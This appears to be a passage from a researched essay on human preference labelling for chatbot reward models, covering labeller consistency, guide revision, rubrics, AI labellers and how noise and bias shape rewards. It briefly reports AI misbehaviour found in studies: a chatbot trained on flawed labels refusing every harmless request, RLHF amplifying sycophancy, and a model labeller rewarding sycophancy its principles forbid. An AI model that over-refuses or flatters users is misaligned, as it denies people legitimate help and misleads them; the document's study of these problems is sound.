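Now suppose a revised guide raises agreement between labellers from 70% to 80% while self-agreement stays at 85%. The share of pairs on which their views differ falls to 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7%. Of the 30 points of disagreement under the old guide, slips alone would have produced 15, the new guide removed ten, and the other five remain. If the project assigned the guides at random, it can attribute the ten-point drop to the revision. The last five points could be real differences of opinion or the result of a gap in both guides.

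The answer is sensitive to the measured self-agreement:

| Situation | Self-agreement | Agreement between labellers | Pairs on which views differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guide | 85% | 70% | 21% |
| Old guide, if memory had raised self-agreement from 80% | 80% | 70% | 17% |
| New guide | 85% | 80% | 7% |
| New guide, if it also makes people steadier | 90% | 80% | 12.5% |

The last row shows why the project has to repeat items under both guides. A clearer guide may well reduce slips, and anyone who reused the 85% from the old guide would then overestimate how far views had converged.

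The model also assumes that slips are independent and equally likely for every person and pair, but people may slip more often on hard pairs. For example, half the pairs might be easy, with self-agreement of 95% and views that differ on 10% of them. The other half might be hard, with self-agreement of 75% and views that differ on 42%. Overall, self-agreement would still be 85% and agreement between people 70%, but views would differ on 26% of all pairs instead of the estimated 21%. Calculating the rates separately for easy and hard pairs would avoid most of this error, if the project has enough repeats.

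Some real data fit the idea that people have stable individual views but score with some noise. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier scores, compared with about 0.67 between different people.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a case where the model fails. Two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. They had evidently changed how they judged the texts between rounds. When people agree with each other more than with their own earlier scores, the formula gives a negative share, and the project should look for what changed before calculating anything else.

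### When there may be no view to measure

A labeller can slip when reporting a view only if they have one, and Ghafouri and colleagues question whether labellers always do. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers about policy were almost unrelated to those they had given months earlier. He called such answers non-attitudes, because people gave them without holding an opinion.

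Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types and looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases where one person's scores for identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points.

| Type | What it means | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
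| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The score reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion or a misread question | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good got 63 and 85 | 1 |

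The researchers propose excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking more carefully where people construct preferences, and repairing the task or screening labellers when a project finds artefacts. They propose training only on genuine preferences.

The examples are convincing, but the counts don't measure how common each type is. Ghafouri and colleagues picked only cases where scores had changed, and they point out that this rules out estimating a base rate. They also assigned the types by judgement. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them. But someone might reasonably score the same greeting differently if it appeared beside a warmer reply the second time.

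Their wider estimates for PRISM are hard to use. In the main analysis, 19.9% of similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, which implies a pool of about 683 pairs. A later check at the same similarity threshold reports 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why the pool grew so much.

For the second dataset, PluriHarms, the researchers tested sensitivity to wording. Nobody had scored the same prompt twice, so they used seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 observations from 100 people. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. On those, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, such as a more graphic request about cruelty to a cat. People scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. These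 reversals and the gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts together made up 11.6% of all observations.

The change in wording may not explain all of the inconsistency. One "equivalent" pair asks how to find weaknesses in an app. The first version adds that the researcher won't exploit them, while the second asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar assurance as a meaningful difference in a pair about self-injury, so it is odd to call these two versions equivalent. More than a fifth of people scored them over 30 points apart, yet the average scores were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3). If the wording had pushed most people in one direction, the averages should have differed. People may have been inconsistent about a borderline request, but we can't tell without showing people the same wording twice.

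A pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls is better evidence, because its average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the wording changed. The researchers also ran a small survey with new wording, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more.

### Removing inconsistent labellers

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked what would happen if a project kept only the consistent people in PluriHarms. They split people at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They then simulated five-person panels, with each panel deciding by majority whether a prompt scored above 50. According to their main text, filtering out the inconsistent people flipped the result for 18.6% of prompts.

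Both headline figures overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the lower-scoring half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts flipped when only the consistent people were counted, and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent people were counted. Filtering out the inconsistent people therefore flipped 11.3% of prompts, which is still a lot for a safety dataset. The headline figure of 18.7% probably comes from adding the two counts.

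A more serious problem is that the measure of inconsistency rises when a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, even though Li and colleagues deliberately had a model generate prompts that ranged from harmless to harmful. The example they gave the model went from how a lock works, to opening one without picks, to breaking into a house without leaving a trace.

A careful person might score those three prompts 5, 45 and 95. Another might regard all questions about opening locks as dangerous and score them 85, 90 and 100. The second person counts as more consistent and has a much higher average, although the first seems to have read more closely. This could explain a good part of why stricter people tended to be more consistent (inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65). The measure doesn't guarantee this pattern, since someone who called everything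 harmless would also count as consistent, but scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

The inconsistency also seems to depend more on the topic than on the person. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between harm themes accounted for about half of the variation left after allowing for personal traits, while differences between people accounted for about 11%. Removing people therefore addresses the smallest source of the problem. A project would probably gain more by rewriting or splitting the questions on themes where nearly everyone is inconsistent.

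Filtering might also remove some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. Women scored slightly higher on the measure, but the difference wasn't significant at the usual level. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed small differences with 97 people in the analysis.

A filter can remove a point of view even if it treats demographic groups equally. Li and colleagues found that people who were more educated, male or more liberal tended to give lower harm scores, and that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, so most lenient people don't belong to an easily identified group. If a filter removed them, a demographic check wouldn't detect it, but the average score would still rise. Any project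 that filters labellers should therefore compare the removed people's choices on ordinary items, as well as their backgrounds, with everyone else's.

The researchers argue that participants were not simply inattentive, because Li and colleagues had already excluded those who failed attention checks, and the rest scored the clear-cut prompts sensibly. This evidence makes general inattention unlikely, but not a lapse on a single item. One of the remaining participants gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. The median participant spent 65 minutes on the main session, which included 60 survey questions, and so averaged less than 26 seconds per prompt.

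Ghafouri and colleagues also reject the objection that errors will average out over many labels. They argue that constructed preferences follow patterns, such as a reaction to certain words, and so are bias rather than noise. They are open to statistical models that represent these patterns. Critics also point out that models trained on human preferences work well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the flaws in the labels may be harmless in ordinary use, or that the tests of those models may have the same flaws. They add that they assume less than current practice does, because they claim only that some labels are invalid, while standard training treats all labels as valid.

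They are more cautious about filtering than the headline figures suggest. They recommend reviewing people and items before excluding them, and say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. They also describe inconsistency as arising when particular people label particular topics, which largely concedes the point about hard items. Their case for building repeats into a dataset seems much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the filtering result.

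### The labeller who always misreads "helpful"

Repeats, rewording and reversed order won't catch a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative". For the user who failed another driving test, this labeller picks the practice plan over the reassurance. If the company meant "supportive", the worked calculation would count this pair among those on which stable views differ, even though the disagreement is about what "helpful" means.

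Researchers who design psychological tests call a question measurement-invariant if it measures the same thing in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for this with interviews and a method called differential item functioning, though they tried neither on their own data.

A simpler warning sign is a labeller whose totals differ from everyone else's. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new labeller found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning labellers found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new labeller's chance-corrected agreement with them was only 0.08 and 0.11. We can tell from figures like these that someone is applying a different standard, but not whose standard matches the guide, since two experienced labellers may have drifted from it in the same way.

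Analysts test for differential item functioning to find differences between groups that appear only on certain items. They match people from each group who answer most items alike, then check which items those people still answer differently. For example, two groups might make the same choices on questions about facts, but when the more informative response is curt, 75% of one group might call it more helpful, compared with 40% of the other. A general difference in care or skill wouldn't produce such a specific gap, so the two groups are probably interpreting "helpful" differently or giving warmth a different weight.

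To separate those two explanations, the project can ask both groups which response is more informative and which is more supportive. If they agree on both, they see the same qualities in the responses. The project can then give a random half of each group a definition of "helpful", such as "By helpful, we mean supportive." If the gap closes among people who read it, the groups were probably using the word differently. If the gap persists, that suggests the groups disagree about what the chatbot should do, or that some people won't apply a definition they dislike.

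Interviews can reach the same answer more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking 10 to 20 labellers how they interpret the criteria. These interviews are best done over a real pair of responses, because most people would probably accept a definition of "helpful" that mentions both information and support. Asking labellers why they chose the practice plan, and what would have made them choose the reassurance, makes them say which matters more.

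If every labeller shares the misreading, comparing their labels won't reveal it. The project then needs gold items on which the two readings give different answers, such as a thorough but cold response against a kind one with less detail. The people who wrote the guide should label those items separately, before anyone else sees them. If they can't agree on the answers, the guide has no agreed meaning, so the labellers haven't misread it.

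## Revising the guide and training the labellers

If a guide's authors can't agree on its test items, they need to rewrite it and check that the new version works before paying for thousands of labels. The usual repair cycle starts with a small pilot in which labellers explain their choices. The authors group the disagreements by cause and write a rule for each cause, with an example and a counterexample. They then retrain the labellers and test the rules on new items.

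### One disputed case, two versions of the guide

When labellers at OpenAI ranked responses to requests about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* to show how labellers fall back on their own assumptions when instructions are incomplete.

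Suppose a pilot turns up the same problem. A user in Leeds writes that they have been thinking about hurting themselves. Response A is sympathetic and gives a US hotline number. Response B is equally sympathetic, asks whether the user is safe right now, and suggests calling the emergency services or a local crisis line. The guide contains only this:

> Prefer the more supportive response. If a user mentions self-harm, a good response directs them to help.

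Of 20 labellers, 11 choose A and nine choose B. Most who choose A explain that it gives the user a number to call immediately, while most who choose B point out that the number is American. Two who choose A admit they missed the mention of Leeds. Those two made a mistake, but the others read the guide correctly and still disagree, so the guide has a gap.

A pilot can be small. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 items to find missing rules before five people labelled each item in the main dataset.

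The guide's writers should group disagreements by cause instead of topic. The Leeds case belongs with one in which a chatbot sends a Canadian to a US tax office, because in both the user can't use the help on offer. A rule about unusable help will cover more new cases than a rule about hotlines. *DiZiNER* (2026), which has AI models act as pilot labellers, uses the same approach. A supervising model looks for recurring disagreements, writes general principles instead of fixes for single cases, resolves conflicts with earlier rules, and puts general rules before exceptions.

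The second version of the guide might read:

> If a user mentions wanting to hurt themselves, prefer the response that directs them to help they can reach. If you don't know where they are, a way to find a local service is better than a number for one country. For example, mark down a response that gives a US hotline number to a user in Leeds, however kind the response is, but not one that gives the same number to a user in Ohio. This rule does not cover requests for statistics about suicide or help with a novel.

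The counterexample keeps labellers from concluding that hotline numbers are bad. The last line follows a distinction in Mu and colleagues' example policy. Under that policy, a chatbot should help with factual questions, recovery and fiction, but if someone wants to harm themselves or asks for methods, it should acknowledge how they feel and decline to give methods.

B now wins the Leeds case. But the new rule doesn't settle whether B would also beat a response that gave the right British number in one cold sentence. The guide's writers could leave that decision to labellers unless the next pilot shows that such cases come up often.

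### Why the test needs new items

Giving labellers the disputed items again is a poor test of a revised rule. They will probably agree this time, partly because they remember the discussion and partly because the rule was written to fit those items.

Agreement on disputed items would rise even without a new rule. Suppose half of a project's items are easy and half are hard, and two labellers agree on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The project gives the items on which one pair of labellers disagreed to another pair, without changing the guide. The second pair will agree on about 57% of them, up from zero, because some of the original disagreements were due to chance.

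The test therefore needs items that nobody has discussed, with some labellers still using the old guide for comparison. It also needs many items, because with only 50 per group, a gap as large as 70% versus 80% agreement would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With 300 per group, that would happen less than 1% of the time, assuming the items are independent.

Some disagreement will remain after any revision, and it is hard to tell whether the guide is still causing it. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* argues that its remaining disagreements were not due to unclear guidelines, because the five labellers gave five different answers on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because even five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time, and an ambiguous rule usually splits people between two answers.

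A new rule also makes some old labels wrong. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, revised its guidelines but had too much data to relabel. The researchers had a model apply the new guidelines to part of the data, then sampled about twice as many items where it contradicted the old label as items where it agreed. This finds outdated labels with less work than relabelling everything, but it will miss any that the model also gets wrong.

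### Asking about one rule at a time

One way to fix a vague question is to split it into narrower ones. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each rule had to make sense by itself. The rule against financial advice included an exception for general questions about investment. Labellers saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had.

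The researchers had people judge the same conversations against specific harm rules and against one general rule about harm. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one. Judging the rules separately also helped the classifiers trained on the labels. One classifier judged each rule separately, and another judged only whether a conversation broke any rule. Given a conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier picked out the one that broke a rule 85% of the time and the second did so 77% of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. These results come from only 538 conversations, but they all favour specific rules.

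The main drawback is repetition. Glaese and colleagues showed people at most five rules at once, so checking a conversation against all 23 would take five passes. But the developer can later change a rule's weight without collecting new labels.

Mu and colleagues used a language model to do the repeated work. They broke OpenAI's policy into true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgemental language. The model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and a simple formula turned those estimates into a reward. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the model's instructions. The largest grading model was right about 94% of the time.

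The chatbot trained with these rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A chatbot trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests.

This comparison doesn't isolate the difference between rules and overall judgements, because the graders also changed from people to a model. The human labels were also flawed. The first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the researchers' test, because too few harmless prompts included a refusal for labellers to mark down. The instructions called for varied responses but didn't specify how often to include a refusal. The researchers discovered the problem only after training, and added refusals by hand before making the comparison.

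Even with explicit rules, the style of the chatbot's replies to requests about self-harm was poor until Mu and colleagues included more of these requests in training. They also expect their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as essay writing.

Later work on rubrics supports that caution. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the lawyers compared some documents in pairs and scored others with detailed rubrics written by experts, so the researchers could check which method better recovered the intended order of quality. On a scale where 1 is the right order and 0 is no relation, comparisons scored 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. On about three-quarters of the rubric criteria, documents of different quality received the same points. Scoring a document with a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for comparing a pair.

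Length accounts for much of this gap. Lawyers picked the better document in 66.9% of comparisons, but Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with the better documents being longer. Without that share, the figure would be about 56%. Rubrics put the better document ahead 54% of the time, and length may have raised that figure too. Rubrics also let a developer see why a document lost, which matters when revising a guide.

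A bad rubric can lead even experienced evaluators to judge poorly. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced evaluators used rubrics to judge 100 pairs of responses. They picked the benchmark's preferred response 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics from Google's Gemini. The human-written rubrics were part of the benchmark, so they may have fitted its answers unusually well, but 61% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

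Models seem to write better rubrics when they learn from people's choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model whose rubrics matched people's preferences between reports in 65.7% of new pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers treat as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling may be higher if the test labels are majority votes, since a majority of three is more consistent than one expert.

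### Training people and settling disputes

Training can help when a rule is clear on paper but hard to apply. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends one or more practice rounds, with a researcher available to answer questions, and short tasks so that people don't tire. In a calibration session, labellers should judge the same items separately before comparing their reasons, so that the most confident person doesn't set the answer for everyone.

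Training labellers is popular, but the evidence that it improves preference labels is limited. Clinicians who trained on one safety form agreed closely, but training was only one possible reason. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' path experiments, only one of the two methods taught carried over to a new game. A project should therefore test trained labellers on kinds of prompts that the training didn't cover.

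Adjudication settles individual disputes, usually by giving them to a senior reviewer. If two labellers agree on 75% of 1,000 items, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 250 disputes will need about 21 hours. That time is easier to justify if the reviewer writes down a reason for each decision and the guide's editors turn recurring reasons into rules. Otherwise the review improves only those 250 labels, and the same disputes will recur.

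Senior people also make mistakes. Glaese and colleagues reproduce their own discussion of Sparrow's reply to a user who wanted a boyfriend. One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, and the first agreed. A third then noticed that Sparrow had called itself "clearly not a male", which might suggest that it had some other gender. If the first researcher had been the only adjudicator, the project would have recorded a false violation and missed the possible one in Sparrow's description of itself.

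When the question asks for a personal opinion, adjudication does harm, because it replaces several real answers with one person's.

A cheaper way to find problems in the guide is to ask labellers to report unclear instructions as they work. A button could let them mark that no rule covers the item, that two rules conflict, or that they don't understand a term. Crowdsourcing projects often do this less formally. The pilot in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* included questions and answers, and InstructGPT's labellers had a shared chat room. Neither project tested how much the questions improved the labels. Labellers paid only for finished tasks lose money when they stop to write a report, so the project should pay for that time.

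Labellers can report only the gaps they notice. Someone who is sure that "supportive" means "gives a phone number" has no reason to report a gap. Mu and colleagues therefore describe weekly audits of labels as part of good data collection. They had told labellers to collect "diverse" responses, for instance, and later had to explain the word with concrete examples.

### Using language models to find the gaps

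A language model can read every disagreement in a pilot and propose a new rule within minutes. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested this on finding names of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. The labellers were also models, so the study doesn't show whether the revised guides would help human labellers.

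The researchers started with human-written guides for three existing datasets. A model labelled ten documents, and software compared its labels with the official ones and identified the most common type of error. The model explained the error, wrote a general rule with an exception, and added it to the guide. The cycle stopped when performance on the ten documents was good enough or no longer improved. The researchers then tested the guide on 100 other documents.

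The table gives F1 scores for a dataset of disease names. An F1 score of 1 means the model found every name and added no false ones.

| Model | Short prompt | Original guide | Revised guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Supplying the original guide helped far more than revising it. Revision typically added 0.01 to 0.03 across the three datasets. The gains were statistically significant on all three for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek.

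The rules looked more effective on the ten documents used to write them. There, GPT-5's first new rule cut one type of missed disease name from seven cases to one, but all of GPT-5's revisions together added only 0.03 on the new documents. The two figures measure different things, but they show how easily a team could overrate a rule by testing it on the documents used to write it. Some revisions also led the model to label things that weren't diseases.

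The method's main attraction is its low cost. On the dataset with the widest range of terms, GPT-5's two rounds cost about $4 and took 28 minutes, and Gemini's single round cost 25 cents and took six minutes. But Kim and colleagues had official labels that defined a correct answer. A team that hasn't decided whether warmth matters more than a phone number has no such labels, and a model that proposes a rule would be making that decision for the team.

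He and colleagues had one model rewrite five vague rules solely to increase agreement, while another judged conversations using 12 styles of interpretation, such as narrow or broad. On 5,000 new conversations, disagreement fell sharply for all five rules. For a rule about torture, slavery and cruelty, it fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where 0 means that all 12 interpretations agree and 1 means that they split evenly.

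The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" these things, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning them. Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But a pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the old rule but clearly satisfies the new one. A neutral answer to someone who asks whether torture is acceptable might also satisfy the new rule. The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule still does what its author wanted.

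### People and models together in Skywork-Reward-V2

A project can give labellers a short guide for each pair instead of making one guide cover everything. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* when they built a set of reward models from public preference data.

For each pair, a language model recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what qualities the user probably wanted. It also wrote instructions for judging that pair. Labellers then judged the pair, using search engines to check facts and AI models to run code. They were not allowed to leave the whole judgement to an AI. Other models labelled far more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers looked for pairs on which their reward model did badly, collected more like them, and repeated the process eight times. A later stage without human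 labellers brought the total to 26 million pairs.

In one experiment, the researchers added human-checked data to a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when labellers saw only the conversation and the responses, by 1.1 when they also had the model's notes and instructions, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI tools. The three sets of pairs could already differ by up to 0.6 points in quality, which could account for the smallest gain but is much less likely to explain the gain from the full protocol.

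Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-checked pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

AI help raised agreement by six points on objective pairs. On subjective pairs, it raised agreement by only one point until the researchers added the examples. The comparison favours the mixed methods because people using AI tools had produced the original labels. For some objective pairs, the labellers had seen an AI verdict first, which may have influenced them.

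Fewer than 20 people labelled the pairs over about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. The price was low partly because they skipped many hard cases, giving priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding those they couldn't decide. In some of the discarded pairs, both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in phrasing.

Even with this help, labellers found some choices ambiguous because of slight differences in tone, or because people expect different amounts of information or caution. In early experiments, which Liu and colleagues describe as under-studied, mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Stating which preference applied to each pair helped prevent this, but someone still has to choose that preference.

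### The case against longer guides

Each fix adds text to the guide, and after a year of weekly revisions it may be too long for anyone to remember. Glaese and colleagues doubt that a person can keep more than a handful of rules in mind, though they offer this as an intuition and call for experiments. Labellers who aren't paid for training time may not read the whole guide.

Narrow rules also miss new cases. A guide that lists approved hotlines by country does not cover a response that recommends a text service or a user who is on a ship. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* warns that rigid rules can keep people from using what they already know, and advises against defining vague concepts exhaustively. For example, most people can recognise a cruel remark without a definition of cruelty.

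A longer guide can also raise agreement for the wrong reason. If five of its rules reward phone numbers, labellers may start looking for digits. They will agree more often and work faster, and the agreement figure won't reveal the problem. Agreement can be excellent even when the categories are poor, as it was for the researchers who put home videos and a crime series in the same category of violence.

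There is, however, strong evidence that some detail helps. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, full criteria produced far more agreement than a one-sentence definition, and Sparrow's specific rules worked better than its general one. Neither experiment tested a guide that had grown over many revisions, so they are better evidence for having clear criteria than for adding rules to an already long guide.

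Labellers don't need to see the whole guide at once, which is the best reply to the objection about memory. A project can teach everyone a short set of principles and show the detailed rule about self-harm only with prompts that mention it. Skywork's instructions for each pair are an extreme version of this approach. Those instructions can be wrong, however, and human checkers rated them 4.0 out of 5 on average.

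To stop labellers from following surface cues, the project needs test pairs in which the worse response contains the cue, such as a response with a useless phone number against good advice without one. Showing labellers fewer rules doesn't fix this problem. The project should also delete rules that no longer change anyone's choices. To find them, it can hide a rule from a random group of labellers and check whether their labels differ from those of labellers who see it.

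### Giving the guide to an AI labeller

An AI model can reread a long guide for every item it labels without getting bored. Different models also tend to give the same labels. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 pairs of responses was close to 80% among people and above 90% among models.

High agreement among models is reassuring when the guide settles the answer. For example, whether a response contains a British phone number is a question of fact, so a model that checks it the same way every time removes unwanted variation. The project still has to compare the model's answers with careful human labels, because models can share a mistake.

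Agreement is less reassuring when a rule allows several readings. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which different models applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. This variation doesn't show up in a project that uses only one model. The labels will be consistent because they follow that model's reading, but a different model might have produced equally consistent labels based on another reading.

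Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe what is lost when a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. "Harmful", for instance, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. People also have to pick a meaning, but a court or a medical body usually does so openly, while a model often answers without showing that it made a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't object to every such choice, since a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

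They also give an example from interview research, where researchers put passages that are hard to categorize in a temporary "miscellaneous" group and come back to them later. Those passages often show that the categories need work. If a model files every passage immediately, researchers can miss this.

The same could have happened in the Leeds case. Under the first version of the guide, an AI labeller might have read "supportive" as "gives a number to call" and picked A every time. The labels would then have agreed perfectly instead of splitting 11 to 9, and the project would have had no reason to look at the phone number.

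A project can guard against this by having several models and people label a sample of items before it hands the work to an AI labeller. If their labels differ, the guide's writers should choose an interpretation and add it to the guide. The AI labeller can then apply a choice that people made openly and can still dispute.

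## Turning disagreeing labels into a training signal

Even with a revised guide and training, labellers will disagree on some pairs of responses, and the developer has to decide what the reward model should learn from those pairs. Random errors weaken the training signal, while a bias that most labellers share can teach the model to prefer the wrong responses.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose a share p of careful labellers would choose response A over response B, but every label has a probability e of flipping at random. A gets a label when someone prefers A and the label doesn't flip, or when someone prefers B and it does:

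observed share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.20, the observed share is 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75. A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

Because of the noise, the project also needs nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure that A leads. Reinforcement learning also pushes the chatbot towards A less strongly. If the penalty for leaving its original behaviour has a strength of 1, a reward gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of A over B by 4, while a gap of 0.75 multiplies them by 2.1.

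The size of the gap matters less if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the order is enough for that purpose. They tested the effect of noise by using an existing reward model to simulate a labeller who made mistakes, mostly on pairs with similar scores. They trained each new reward model on 40,000 labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Performance fell as errors increased. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, a simpler method that classified each response separately as a winner or loser held up better. The experiments used small models that are now old, and they did not test the effect of bias because the simulated mistakes had no consistent direction.

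Noise does more damage when it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose labellers value accuracy at 1.39 points and warmth at 0.5. Factual errors are hard to spot, so 40% of the labels that depend on accuracy flip, compared with 5% of those that depend on warmth. The reward model then learns a value of 0.24 for accuracy and 0.45 for warmth. If it adds these values, it scores a warm but inaccurate answer above a curt but accurate one, although the labellers care almost three times as much about accuracy as about warmth.

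### Bias reverses the order

Suppose the shorter of two responses is better by 0.5 points, but labellers add 0.8 points to the longer one for its length without realising it. The longer response then leads by 0.3 points, so the shorter one gets only 43% of the labels, compared with the 62% that unbiased labellers would have given it.

With 100 labels, there is still about a 5% chance that most favour the shorter response. With 1,000 labels, the chance is less than one in a million, so the extra labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

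The reward models that Buyl and colleagues tested fit this account, since they departed from consensus less often than their training labels did but kept much the same priorities.

### Biases in human and AI labels

A bias can be too small for anyone to notice in their own choices. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether human feedback could explain why chatbots overuse certain words. They compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before training on human preferences and one from after, continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6, and "underscore" 124.9 times, up from 4.3. But it had also received other kinds of training, so this comparison can't establish that human feedback caused the increase.

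The researchers then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between abstracts on the same topic, one with many of these words and one with few. They excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

This result is weaker than its main significance test (p < 0.01) suggests, because that test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 choices. A second analysis, which allows for repeated people and items, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could easily be chance. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

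If the preference is real, though, training with a weak penalty (a strength of 0.1) could make the favoured version about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other. Juzek and Ward can't tell whether the preference comes from the labellers' age, their dialect or the task itself. People who skim an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

Training doesn't amplify every bias in this way. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy grows when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the original chatbot's high-scoring responses. The paper also derives a correction that keeps the trained chatbot as close as possible to what RLHF would usually produce, without letting sycophancy rise above its original level.

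AI labellers can also have biases that their instructions forbid. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a model turn Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria. Three smaller models then scored responses on 89 of these criteria and ranked the same responses by the principles themselves. The researchers used the rankings to work out how much weight each criterion carried.

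The principles discourage sycophancy, but the labels from one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, rewarded it. The weight on sycophancy was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, so not all AI labellers share this flaw. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and replace the reward with a penalty. After training with the penalty, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it, even for a type of text left out of the training.

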